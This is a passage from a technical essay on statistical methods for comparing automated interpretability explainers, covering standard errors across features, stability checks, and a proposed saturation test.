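Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *automating interpretability with agents 2*, give no error bars for their averages. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends publishing the differences between systems on the same items, with their standard errors. Without the per-feature differences, their spread has to be an assumption. If they have a standard deviation of 10 points, the standard error of the average difference over 27 features is

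$$\frac{10}{\sqrt{27}}\approx1.9 .$$

Delphi's lead of 2.2 points over the agent then has a 95% interval from −1.8 to 6.2, so the data don't show which is better. The experts score 14.0 points below the agent, with an interval from 10.0 to 18.0, so chance in the choice of features can't plausibly explain the gap.

The correlation provides a check on the assumed standard deviation of 10 points for the differences. If both methods' scores have standard deviation $s$ across features and correlation $r$, their differences have standard deviation $s\sqrt{2(1-r)}$. With $r=0.81$, a standard deviation of 10 for the differences implies that $s$ is about 16 points. If $s$ were only 10, the differences would have a standard deviation of 6.2, and the interval for Delphi's lead would still include zero, running from −0.2 to 4.6. The conclusion about the experts is safer, because their deficit would remain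 clear unless the differences had a standard deviation above 35 points.

Counting verdicts instead of features would make the results look much more certain than they are. At 200 passages per feature, each method gets 5,400 detection verdicts. If these were independent, Delphi's 4.2-point lead over the agent would have a standard error of 0.7 points, so it would be nearly six standard errors. But all 200 verdicts on a feature depend on the same explanation. With the assumed 10-point spread between features, the lead is only 2.2 standard errors, and probably fewer, because differences on one test are likely to vary more than differences in an average of three. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing evaluation results, warns that standard errors which allow for repeated sampling of the same item can be more than three times the naive ones.

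More test passages would help very little. At scores around 85%, sampling 200 passages accounts for about 13 of the assumed 100 squared points of variance in the difference between two explanations' scores. Removing that noise entirely would lower the standard error from 1.9 to 1.8 points, whereas doubling the number of features would lower it to 1.4. A study would need about 160 features to detect a true difference of 2.2 points with 80% power.

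### A stability check and a test for saturation

Van der Ben and colleagues propose checking that scores are stable before interpreting a difference between SAEs. The researcher repeats the evaluation several times while changing one arbitrary factor, by default the draw, since it is the easiest to repeat. An ICC below 0.5 means the scores are unreliable. The overlap between the top-scoring features on different runs should also be at least twice that expected by chance. Across draws, detection fails the ICC requirement on both Pythia and Apertus. Its top-ten overlap just passes on Pythia, at 2.09 times chance, and fails on Apertus, at 0.99.

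They also ask papers to report the corpus, the number of activating examples and how they were chosen, the number of draws, the explainer's name and version, and at least one measure of stability. Passing the check doesn't guarantee valid scores. For example, one Apertus feature was explained as headings and titles on the Pile and as assembly code on GitHub, but its detection scores were similar, at 0.60 and 0.65.

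The check concerns features, so a study of explainers should adapt it by calculating the average difference between explainers on each draw and reporting how much that difference varies. Showing a tie takes more than a nonsignificant difference, since a small enough study will almost always produce one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) uses a more suitable design, though for a different problem. It compares models on the same questions and includes a null test on two samples of the same model, where any difference must be noise. It also sets in advance how small a difference counts as none. The earlier method it adapts included positive controls, cases with a known effect that a working test should detect.

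A saturation test for explanations could report four results:

1. the average difference between explainers on the same features, with an interval calculated by resampling whole features
2. the difference between two independent runs of one explainer, as the null test
3. whether the first interval lies inside a margin chosen beforehand
4. the difference in score between pairs of explanations where one is known to be better

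The last result distinguishes a plateau from saturation. Suitable pairs of explanations could come from features with known rules, like the synthetic ones Zhang and Wang used, or from cases like "stop", where one explanation is clearly too broad. If the test doesn't score the better explanation above the worse one, it is saturated for that kind of fault, however steady its scores are. If it does, and the difference between the explainers' scores is within the margin, the explainers are about equally good at avoiding that fault.

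The 2026 experiment is too small to show even that the two methods are tied. A standard equivalence test at the 5% level checks whether the 90% confidence interval falls within a chosen margin. Under the same assumption about spread, the interval for Delphi's lead runs from −1.1 to 5.5 points, so the test would be inconclusive with a margin of 3 points. If the two methods were equal, the test would need about 95 features to have 80% power to show that they are within 3 points of each other.
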